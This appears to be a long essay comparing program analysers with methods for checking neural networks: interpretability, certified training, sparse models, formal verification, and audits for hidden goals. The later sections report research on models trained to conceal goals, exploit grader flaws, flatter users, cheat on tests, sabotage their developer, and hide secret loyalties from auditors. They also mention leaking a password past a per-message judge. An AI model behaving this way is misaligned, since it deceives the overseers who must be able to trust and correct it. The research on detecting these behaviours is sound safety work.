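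The method also took as given which earlier words the attention layers drew on. Transformers often use an induction head to complete a text such as "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". This component finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. The traced graph showed that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model drew on that word. Anthropic later extended the method to explain why attention layers draw on particular words.

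Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the texts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These figures are from 2025, and tools have improved since then. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) uses a newer method that divides up the model's weights. Its graphs show how strongly one component influences another on a given text, but one still can't compute the model's output from them without running the model.

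A procedure summary has to pass this test because it replaces the procedure's code at every call. A graph of influences for one text is more like a record of one run of a program. It may be accurate and useful, but it can't replace the component on other texts.

When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, its effects one layer later were reasonably similar in the imitation and the original, but the differences grew with each further layer. As in the compact proofs, good descriptions of single layers may therefore not combine into a good description of the whole network.

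### Components that compensate

When one part of a network is removed, other parts sometimes make up for some of the loss, so the effect is harder to predict than it would be if the parts interacted little. In one well-studied circuit, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy "Mary" to the end. When researchers remove these heads, others that had contributed little take over some of the work, and heads that had made "Mary" less likely have a weaker effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mentions similar compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B.

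Much of this may not be a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that, even in the intact model, the strength of the opposition depends on the heads it opposes. Suppose the copying heads add 10 points to the score for "Mary" and the opposing heads always subtract 40% of that, leaving a total of 6. Removing the copying heads also removes the 4 points of opposition, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. No component has taken over the copying heads' work, although the 4-point difference looks like repair.

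In other cases, components do contribute more. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in the small model Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct route from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the same response. The interaction seems to depend on indirect routes too, which are harder to describe briefly.

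A test that removes one component can therefore underestimate its importance. Components can still be described, but the description of a head may have to mention several other heads. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found are a more favourable case, since fixing all of them at once nearly eliminated the preference for the right verb.

Another way to look for parts is to use only the weights and ignore what the parts do. This method treats each neuron as a point, connects the points according to the size of the weights between them, and divides them into groups so that little of the total weight runs between groups. If the connections inside a group have a total weight of 30 and those leaving it have a total weight of 10, a quarter of the group's connection weight crosses its boundary. Trained networks typically divide somewhat better than networks with random weights, but the groups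 tend to remain heavily connected, so they look little like procedures that exchange a few values.

This is weaker evidence against separate parts than it may seem. A large weight has no effect while the neuron it comes from is inactive, and most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token. Two circuits could therefore share many connections and still rarely interfere with each other.

### Compared with compiled programs

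Like machine code, a network's weights are unreadable at first sight. A compiler usually discards variable names and comments when it translates a program into machine code, and the result can be many megabytes of numbers. Reverse engineers, who work out what such programs do, seldom try to understand all of it and instead look for the piece that matters to them.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the code that checks a serial number. When the number is wrong, the program calls the operating system to open a message window. The engineer can pause the program at this call and list the procedures that are running, one of which is probably the check. Engineers can also look for recurring patterns. For example, a long stretch of decimal arithmetic in code that receives image files is likely to be decompressing a picture.

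Both techniques work because the compiler keeps much of the programmer's structure. Most procedures remain separate and still call one another. Inputs such as image files have documented formats. An engineer can also ask how a sensible programmer would have solved the problem. Tools now turn machine code into something resembling the original source.

Much of the work of understanding a network is finding out how it represents its inputs, and engineers cannot ask a programmer what was intended. They can look for recurring patterns, such as induction heads, which researchers have found in many transformers. But a single pass through a transformer has no equivalent of a procedure call. Each layer's weights normally apply once per pass, so an operation needed in two layers must have a separate copy in each.

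Ameisen and colleagues found something that looks like such duplication. They wrote twelve texts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, only features that were each active in some. Some of this duplication may come from the imitation network, because its features became more specific as the researchers made it larger.

### Unfamiliar or hidden?

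A network's weights could be hard to read because we haven't learned how, or because something has shaped them to defeat our methods. Better tools should make structure that is only unfamiliar steadily easier to read, but hidden structure may change in response to the tools, as malware does.

Recent work on neurons suggests that much of the difficulty in understanding them came from unfamiliarity. The neuron for "John" didn't change when Shone and Dunlap looked at its output instead of its inputs. Cammarata reports a similar experience with InceptionV1, an old image model. Almost no neuron in its last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Other researchers had introduced these changes to help deep layers learn, not to make them easier to interpret.

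There is also little reason to expect ordinary training to favor structures that defeat interpretability tools, because the loss on a text depends on the predicted tokens, not on whether a researcher can interpret the neurons that produced them. Some structure may still have no short description, as Gross and colleagues suspect of the small leftover errors in their transformers.

Training can, however, conceal knowledge in a model even when that isn't its purpose. Developers use unlearning methods to remove dangerous knowledge, and judge success by whether the model still answers questions about it. A model can do equally well on this test whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested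 appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Analysing neurons helped to show how the unlearning methods worked, so the methods hid the knowledge from the questions but not from this kind of analysis. It also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into other models. The auditor compared each neuron in the modified model with the same neuron in the original. This requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Fine-tuning, the additional training that produced the behaviours, reused functions that neurons already had, which probably also helped. None of these models had been trained to evade an analysis of its neurons.

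### Typical and rare behaviour

Most of this evidence is about typical text, while the failures that developers fear may be rare. Suppose a model's average loss is 2 bits per token, so the permitted 2.9% increase in loss is 0.058 bits. If removing some neurons destroys a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million, and adds 20 bits to the loss there, the average rises by 0.00002 bits. The permitted increase is 2,900 times as large, so researchers could discard all the neurons behind such a behaviour without noticing.

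Individual neurons have rare functions too. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mostly about Colorado but also has a rare function concerning tornadoes. A short description based on typical text could easily omit the tornado function.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, therefore asks which texts the Goodfire researchers sampled, and proposes trying their methods on gibberish, malicious requests and patterns that a model has to learn from the text in front of it. The malware request in mixed capitals gives some reason for concern, because the imitation network failed on precisely the kind of unusual text that an attacker might use. It was a single example, though, and studies that work directly with a model's own neurons don't rely on such an imitation.

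Agents can also search for unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write texts that activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This can reveal what a known neuron does in extreme cases, but someone first has to pick the right neuron, and a rare behaviour may depend on an unusual combination of many neurons.

Static analysis of code has less trouble with rare cases. Infer can report a null pointer on a path that no customer has ever taken, because the path is in the code whether or not anyone runs it. Most studies of neurons and circuits start from activations on sampled texts, so they are closer to testing. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the connections between features from the weights, without choosing a text. They found most of these connections hard to understand, partly because many large weights link features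 that are rarely or never active together. The method worked for adding small numbers, where features for a sum like 6 + 9 connect to features for answers ending in 5.

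## Can networks be built to suit the checker, as code is?

Analysis works on ordinary code partly because programmers change the code to fit the analyser. A Kotlin programmer adds a test for `null`, and Facebook's developers rewrite lines that Infer reports. Some languages and coding standards go further and forbid whatever a checker can't handle. Developers can also train networks to be easier to check, but so far they have to give up more than programmers do.

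### Rust and Android

C and C++ programs can use memory after releasing it or write past the end of an array, and attackers exploit such errors. Rust gives programmers similar speed and control, but its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. One of its rules is that code can't change a value while an ordinary reference to that value is still in use:

```
let mut names = vec!["Ada"];
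let first = &names[0];
names.push("Alan");
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `first` refers to the first entry of a list, and the next line adds an entry. If the list has outgrown its memory, `push` moves it elsewhere and releases the old memory, which the last line would then read. Rust rejects the program even if the list has room for the new entry. The programmer can print the name before adding the new one, or make a copy. A function's declared types also state how long its references stay valid, so programmers in effect write part of the procedure summary themselves, and the compiler checks each function separately.

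Android's developers now write much of their new code in Rust. According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 such vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's total for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its historical data for C and C++.

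An estimate based on one bug is very uncertain, and people have had longer to search the old code. But even if people found another 100 bugs in the Rust code, the rate would be about 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than in the old code.

Programmers have to learn Rust's rules and rewrite correct code that breaks them. They can also put code in a block marked `unsafe`, which permits a few operations that the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. At Google the rules seem to save time overall. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review, and developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and developers may use the two languages for different parts of Android.

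The guarantee is narrow. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities now have other causes, which Rust's memory rules don't address.

### Restricted C and eBPF

Standards for safety-critical software restrict how programmers use C. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten such rules. They forbid recursion and allocating memory after startup, and they require every loop to have a limit that a tool can confirm. Functions should fit on a printed page. The flight software that Astrée analysed also had no recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

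Under these rules, a programmer has to plan for the largest case. A navigation program that accepts up to 1,000 waypoints must reserve space for all of them, even if most flights use ten, and must refuse the 1,001st. Algorithms that are simplest to write with recursion, such as searching a tree, must be written without it.

The Linux kernel enforces its restrictions automatically for eBPF programs, which users load into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. An error in one could crash the whole machine, so a verifier examines each program before it runs. It follows the paths through the program and tracks the range of each value. Suppose `table` has 16 entries and `i` can't be negative:

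```
if (i < 16)
    total = total + table[i];
```

The verifier accepts this because `i` lies between 0 and 15 when the program reads the table. Without the test, it rejects the program, even if the author knows from elsewhere that `i` is always small. It also rejects any program that it can't finish checking within a million instructions. Until 2019 it allowed no loops.

Sometimes the compiler rearranges a test so that the verifier no longer connects the test with the value it protects. The programmer then has to rewrite code that was already correct. The verifier has also had bugs that let attackers take control of the kernel, so many Linux systems allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs.

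Pérez-Acle proves that, to succeed, such a gatekeeper only needs a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may reject other safe programs. The kernel's developers can enlarge this set when users need more, as they did when they began to allow bounded loops.

### Training with a provable bound

Certified training is the closest equivalent for networks. It adds a provable bound to the loss, so that gradient descent favours networks that a verifier can handle. Consider this small network, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is positive:

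y = w·max(x, 0) − w·max(x, 0)

The output is always 0, so gradient descent on an ordinary loss doesn't change w. Range analysis treats the two equal terms as independent, so it gives y the range [−w, w]. If the loss also penalises the width of this range, training shrinks w towards 0. The network still computes the same function, but range analysis now gives almost the exact range.

For an image classifier, the relevant number is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Suppose it is 3 for a certain picture. An attack that searches for a harmful small change to the picture gets it down to 1, while range analysis guarantees only that it stays above −4. The true minimum is somewhere between −4 and 1, so the classifier may be robust even though the proof fails. The corresponding losses satisfy

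L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_bound

Training on L_attack alone gives networks that resist attacks well. But according to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, verifiers can't certify these networks in a reasonable time. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't make a network easy to check. Training on L_bound alone makes verification easy but costs a lot of accuracy. Recent methods combine the two, for example as

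L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_bound

with α between 0 and 1.

Researchers often test these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of the test pictures correctly. A network trained with MTL-IBP, which uses the combined loss above, labels about 80% correctly when the guarantee covers changes of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. For about 63% of the pictures, the label is correct and a verifier can prove that no such change alters it. When the guarantee covers changes of up to 8, these figures fall to about 53% and 35%.

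Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a network using a second, attack-resistant network as its teacher. Their method raises the provable share by up to 5.4 percentage points over another way of using a teacher. Such comparisons may overstate progress, because *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the advantage of recent methods drops significantly when researchers tune the older ones equally well.

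Plain ranges work better in training than linear bounds, even though linear bounds are more precise. De Palma attributes this to the looser bounds being smoother, which makes them easier to optimize with gradient descent.

A Rust programmer can usually rewrite a function the compiler rejects without changing what it does. Certified training changes the network's answers, and on CIFAR-10 many more of them are wrong than after ordinary training. In return, developers get a guarantee that tiny changes to particular pictures won't change the network's answers.

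### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that people can understand more easily. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe transformers they trained on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron has only a few connections.

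The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit is much closer to a procedure with limited effects than what researchers usually find in a trained network.

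Another circuit determines how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models offer a better balance of ability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

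Small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same removal procedure to a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 components did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the full model had no reason to have learned it. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 components. The procedure can apparently create a behaviour, instead of finding one, by removing the right components. Drori attributes this to the procedure rather than to sparse training.

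Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by examining one weight at a time. They had a language model describe when each weight matters, then tested the description on new text. The descriptions passed for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most of the remaining weights in the sparse models lack a reliable short description.

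Other researchers limit how many neurons are active at once, rather than how many weights a network has. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model trained on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer and at most eight of them active for each token. Another model, given short descriptions of these neurons, was right 87% of the time about whether they would be active in a given text. It was right 61% of the time for an ordinary model with the same loss, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

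In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters. They estimate that it costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. It matched or outperformed an ordinary model with an added interpretability tool on several measures, such as how well researchers could steer its output.

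It may also be possible to simplify a finished model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued training a model with 7 billion parameters to use as few attention connections between positions as possible, while keeping its loss below a limit. The model kept about 0.44% of these connections, and its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. In their experiments, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. The method simplifies only the attention layers.

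These networks are easier to study, but none has a guarantee about its behaviour like Rust's guarantee about memory. Fewer connections might make compact proofs easier by leaving fewer small errors to bound, but the researchers didn't attempt such proofs.

### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of checking for it afterwards. They would build systems from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property and preserve it, so that every resulting system would have it too. They also require that the system always halts.

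Whether this works depends on the property. If two components always halt, running one after the other also halts. But a loop around a component that always halts may run forever. For example, each step of the Goldbach program finishes, but nobody knows whether the whole program does. Melo and colleagues recognise this problem and propose limiting the number of steps.

Other properties can fail when components are combined, even without loops. Suppose one component summarises a customer's file for that customer, and another posts text on a public website. Neither reveals a secret on its own, but together they can publish the file's contents. To prevent this, developers need a stronger property, such as a requirement that private data is labelled and that the second component rejects labelled text. Rust's designers found rules of this kind for memory. Melo and colleagues assume that suitable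 operations exist for alignment, but they leave the hardest part, finding those operations, undone.

Melo and colleagues give one construction that works for any network that halts. A judge function J(i, o) determines whether output o is acceptable for input i. If it isn't, the system returns a standard output that the judge accepts. It is easy to prove that the judge accepts everything the system returns, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. But someone has to define the judge, and they concede that this is the main difficulty in practice.

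A judge that examines outputs separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. An AI agent could reveal a password one letter at a time in messages that each look harmless. To catch this, the judge would need to check the whole history.

Halting is less important than the title suggests. The A340's flight control program repeats its cycle indefinitely, and Astrée could still prove that it has no run-time errors. A program can also do harm, such as deleting every file, and then halt. Melo and colleagues accept that halting doesn't guarantee alignment and only makes it decidable, though deciding it may take more resources than is practical.

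They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form

U = R − C

where R is the reward for the state it reaches, and C is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This would stop a system that really maximises U, but whether a trained network does so is exactly what a checker would have to establish. A counter outside the network, which cuts it off after a fixed number of steps, is more reliable.

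### Letting the network write the code

For some tasks, developers can avoid checking a network by having it write a conventional program. A person specifies what the program must do, the network writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a much simpler proof checker rejects the proof if it contains a mistake.

Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The one for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years by 2009, including work on reusable tools. AI is reducing that work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications, mostly for small programming problems. The models produced verified programs for 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since then. The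 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 shows that AI can now produce enormous machine-checked proofs. But a large software system also needs a specification that fits its users and surroundings.

A proof shows only that a program meets that specification, so a wrong program can pass if the specification is incomplete. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and requires only that the result be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The specification must also require that the result contain the same items as the input.

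The best candidates for conventional code are tasks that people can specify completely. Gross and colleagues had to study their small transformers carefully to guarantee 95% average accuracy at picking the largest of four numbers, whereas a programmer can write `max(a, b, c, d)` and prove it right for every input. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes to save memory, so a computer with enough memory could use the table instead. File readers, access controls and payment calculations are also good candidates.

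Recognising a cat or understanding a customer's complaint is different, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every input. Developers can move part of such a task into code. A language model might read an invoice and propose a payment, while a verified program checks that the recipient is on an approved list and the amount is below a limit. The program's proof would then cover every payment the system makes, however the model behaves. But if the model misread the invoice, the system could still overpay an approved supplier, as long as the payment was below the limit.

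## What would a checker look for in a network's goals?

Most of the errors that program analysers find would be errors in any program. Astrée checks for divisions by zero, Infer for null pointers, and Zoncolan for text that travels from an attacker to a dangerous command. The rules for finding these errors don't depend on what the program is for, so a few specialists can write them once and apply them to many programs.

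A program without run-time errors can still do the wrong job. A checker needs a specification of the correct pay to detect that a payroll program pays everyone twice. A network with the wrong goal also runs without crashing, and a checker would need a precise statement of the intended goal to detect the error.

### Specifying a small kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work such a statement can take. A kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. It is written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle and is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 11 of the project's 20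 person-years.

The work uncovered more than 100 defects in the C code. It also led to hundreds of changes in the specifications, some of which corrected errors in the design. Specifications are long technical documents, and people make mistakes when writing them.

The 2009 proof assumed that several things worked correctly, including the compiler, the start-up code and the hardware. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler for some processors. Researchers also had to prove separately that the specification is good. In 2011 and 2013 they showed that a system that meets it, if suitably configured, stops programs from altering or reading each other's data, though a program may still learn something from how long operations take.

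All this was possible because engineers had already decided what the kernel should do and written it down in a few thousand lines, but nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot.

### Recovering the rules from the code

When nobody has written a specification, an analyser can sometimes infer part of it. Dawson Engler, who later co-founded Coverity, and colleagues showed how in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001). Some errors show up as contradictions, as in this simplified example:

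```
if (card == NULL)
    print(card->id);
```

The test makes sense only if `card` can be null, and the next line makes sense only if it isn't. One of the two must be wrong, and the analyser can report this without any information about what a card is.

Other rules have to come from statistics. Suppose code that calls `lock` nearly always calls `unlock` later. Let n be the number of calls to `lock`, e the number that `unlock` follows, and p₀ the share one would expect without a rule, for which Engler and colleagues typically used 0.9. They ranked possible rules by

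z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If `unlock` follows 999 times out of 1,000, z is about 10, so the rule is probably real and the single exception is probably a bug. If it follows 8 times out of 10, z is about −1, and the two missing calls are weak evidence of bugs. The method found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD.

The analyser treats what programmers usually do as correct. If every driver failed to release a certain lock, no driver would deviate from the others and the analyser would report nothing.

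One could examine a network in the same way, by looking for inputs on which it departs from its usual behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have 14 different hidden behaviours, so that researchers could practise finding them. One behaviour is to give researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An auditor could expose it by submitting the same essay under different names. Another is to flatter every user. Flattery is then the model's usual behaviour, and the model would depart from it only by failing to flatter someone.

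Comparing the model with others might reveal the flattery, unless their developers had also trained them to please users. And some deviations are correct. A chatbot that answers thousands of chemistry questions and refuses one about nerve gas is behaving as its developers intended.

### Specifying effects on the world

The robustness proofs for image classifiers mostly don't address goals, since they require only that tiny changes to an input leave the answer the same. A network that flatters everyone could fully meet a similar condition.

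*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifying a system's effects. In its framework, a world model describes the effects of each output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Astrée's users supply a very small world model when they state the ranges of the aircraft's sensors.

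Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. At level 3, engineers routinely write formal rules for limited properties, such as that a drone stays inside a safe region. At level 4, the rules are formal but a neural network connects some of their terms to the world. For example, a rule might forbid a robot arm to move while a person is within two metres, with a network deciding what counts as a person. A proof that the arm follows this rule is reliable only to the extent that the network identifies people correctly.

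Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the specification for chatbots is hard to write. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the checker needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

Großmann argues that human values don't supply a single, fixed target, because people's values conflict and change over time, and AI systems may change them too. Even narrow targets involve a choice. When researchers removed stereotypes from a language system, someone had to decide which associations were harmful. The researchers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

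The world model has attracted even more criticism. Dickson points out in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the harm occurs in the physical world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also argues that determining whether an arbitrary virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do.

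A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals are narrower than this. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model needn't be exact, and gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Range analysis relies on the same idea.

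This reply is convincing for a machine in a controlled setting, but much weaker for a system that talks to people. A range that covers everything a person might do after reading a message includes terrible things, so the verifier would have to reject almost every message, just as a sound analyser raises alarms nearly everywhere after an `eval`. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, makes a related complaint in a comment on the reply. He thinks the framework suits closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, while its advocates justify it by the dangers of general AI systems. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

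Small errors in the world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand.

One response is to prove less at a time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a simple, trusted controller stands by while an advanced one runs the machine. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the machine stays in a state from which the simple controller could recover. This avoids the need for a full definition of safety, but it works only if the backup can recover, as when a drone lands. A chatbot has no equivalent way to undo the effect of a message someone has already read.

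### Inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal. They were studying how machines could learn what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. A checker therefore can't work out a network's goal just by watching it, and then leave people to judge whether the goal is acceptable.

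They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Consider a warehouse robot that always takes a parcel to the shelf on its label. Each row of this table explains everything it does:

| Reward for each shelf | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for the labelled shelf, 0 for the others | Choose the highest reward |
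| −1 for the labelled shelf, 0 for the others | Choose the lowest reward |
| 0 for every shelf | Ignore rewards and choose the labelled shelf |

The robot in the first row has the goal of delivering parcels correctly and pursues it well. The robot in the second row has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible. More observation can't tell the two apart, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

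Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because the second row differs from the first only by two minus signs and is almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. They argue that, in any reasonable programming language, degenerate explanations like the one in the third row are simpler than a realistic account of a person's aims and mistakes. To rule them out, an observer has to assume something that behaviour can't confirm, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

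The three robots do the same thing everywhere, so if one is safe, they all are. Their internal differences would matter if developers later improved the planner, because the second robot would then start putting parcels on the wrong shelves. The proof also assumes the observer sees only behaviour. Someone who can read a network's weights might find one part that scores outcomes and another that picks the outcome with the highest score, though a trained network need not be divided this way.

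In practice, nobody knows what a network would do in every situation. Developers see how it behaves in tests and want to predict how it will behave elsewhere, which would be easier if they knew its goal. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* compares a network that aims to tell people the truth with one that aims to tell them the truth until it has power over humanity and to lie afterwards. The two would behave the same way in any test that researchers can safely carry out.

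*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a simpler example. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava, and guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test maps. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. A second relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third has the goal of saving steps, and takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. All three pass every test, but only the first is safe on maps without guardrails.

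Santos-Grueiro proves that no test can distinguish systems that differ only where it doesn't look, which is close to Agarwal's argument about finite tests. A second result is more useful in practice:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between tests and real use in how likely the system is to take any given kind of action. I is the information, in nats, that the system receives about whether it is in a test or in real use. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1. Tests that closely resemble real use therefore limit how differently a system can behave, whatever its goal. But the limit is loose, since with V at 0.1, harmful actions that make up 1% of the total in tests could still make up 11% in real use.

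### Searching for a hidden goal

It may be possible to find the goals of particular models even if inferring goals is impossible in general. To test this, researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask others to look for it. Anthropic published the first large experiment of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from the automatic graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' flaws. One invented flaw was that the graders gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its goal.

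Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to AI agents. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic developed the agents on this task, so success rates may be lower on other models.

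Sheshadri and colleagues tested more cases, implanting each of 14 behaviours in four ways to make 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at the implanted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which had a second model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Other models had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools' average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

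Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that showed which features were active. But overall, methods that used only the model's text worked better.

Agents also saw good evidence and missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. An interpretability tool showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that testing a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. An analyser that looks for null pointers avoids this difficulty because its makers chose the hypothesis in advance.

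Knowing what to look for seems to help with networks too. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* on an audit of five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor knew he was looking for sabotage, but not which models were saboteurs. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor then had two hours to review the results. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was guilty, and put the chance of guilt below 50% for each innocent model. The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when it summarised thousands of them.

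These saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a harder case, in which models secretly favoured a particular party. None of five standard techniques detected the loyalty before the auditors learned whose interests the model served, and the techniques rarely detected it even afterwards.

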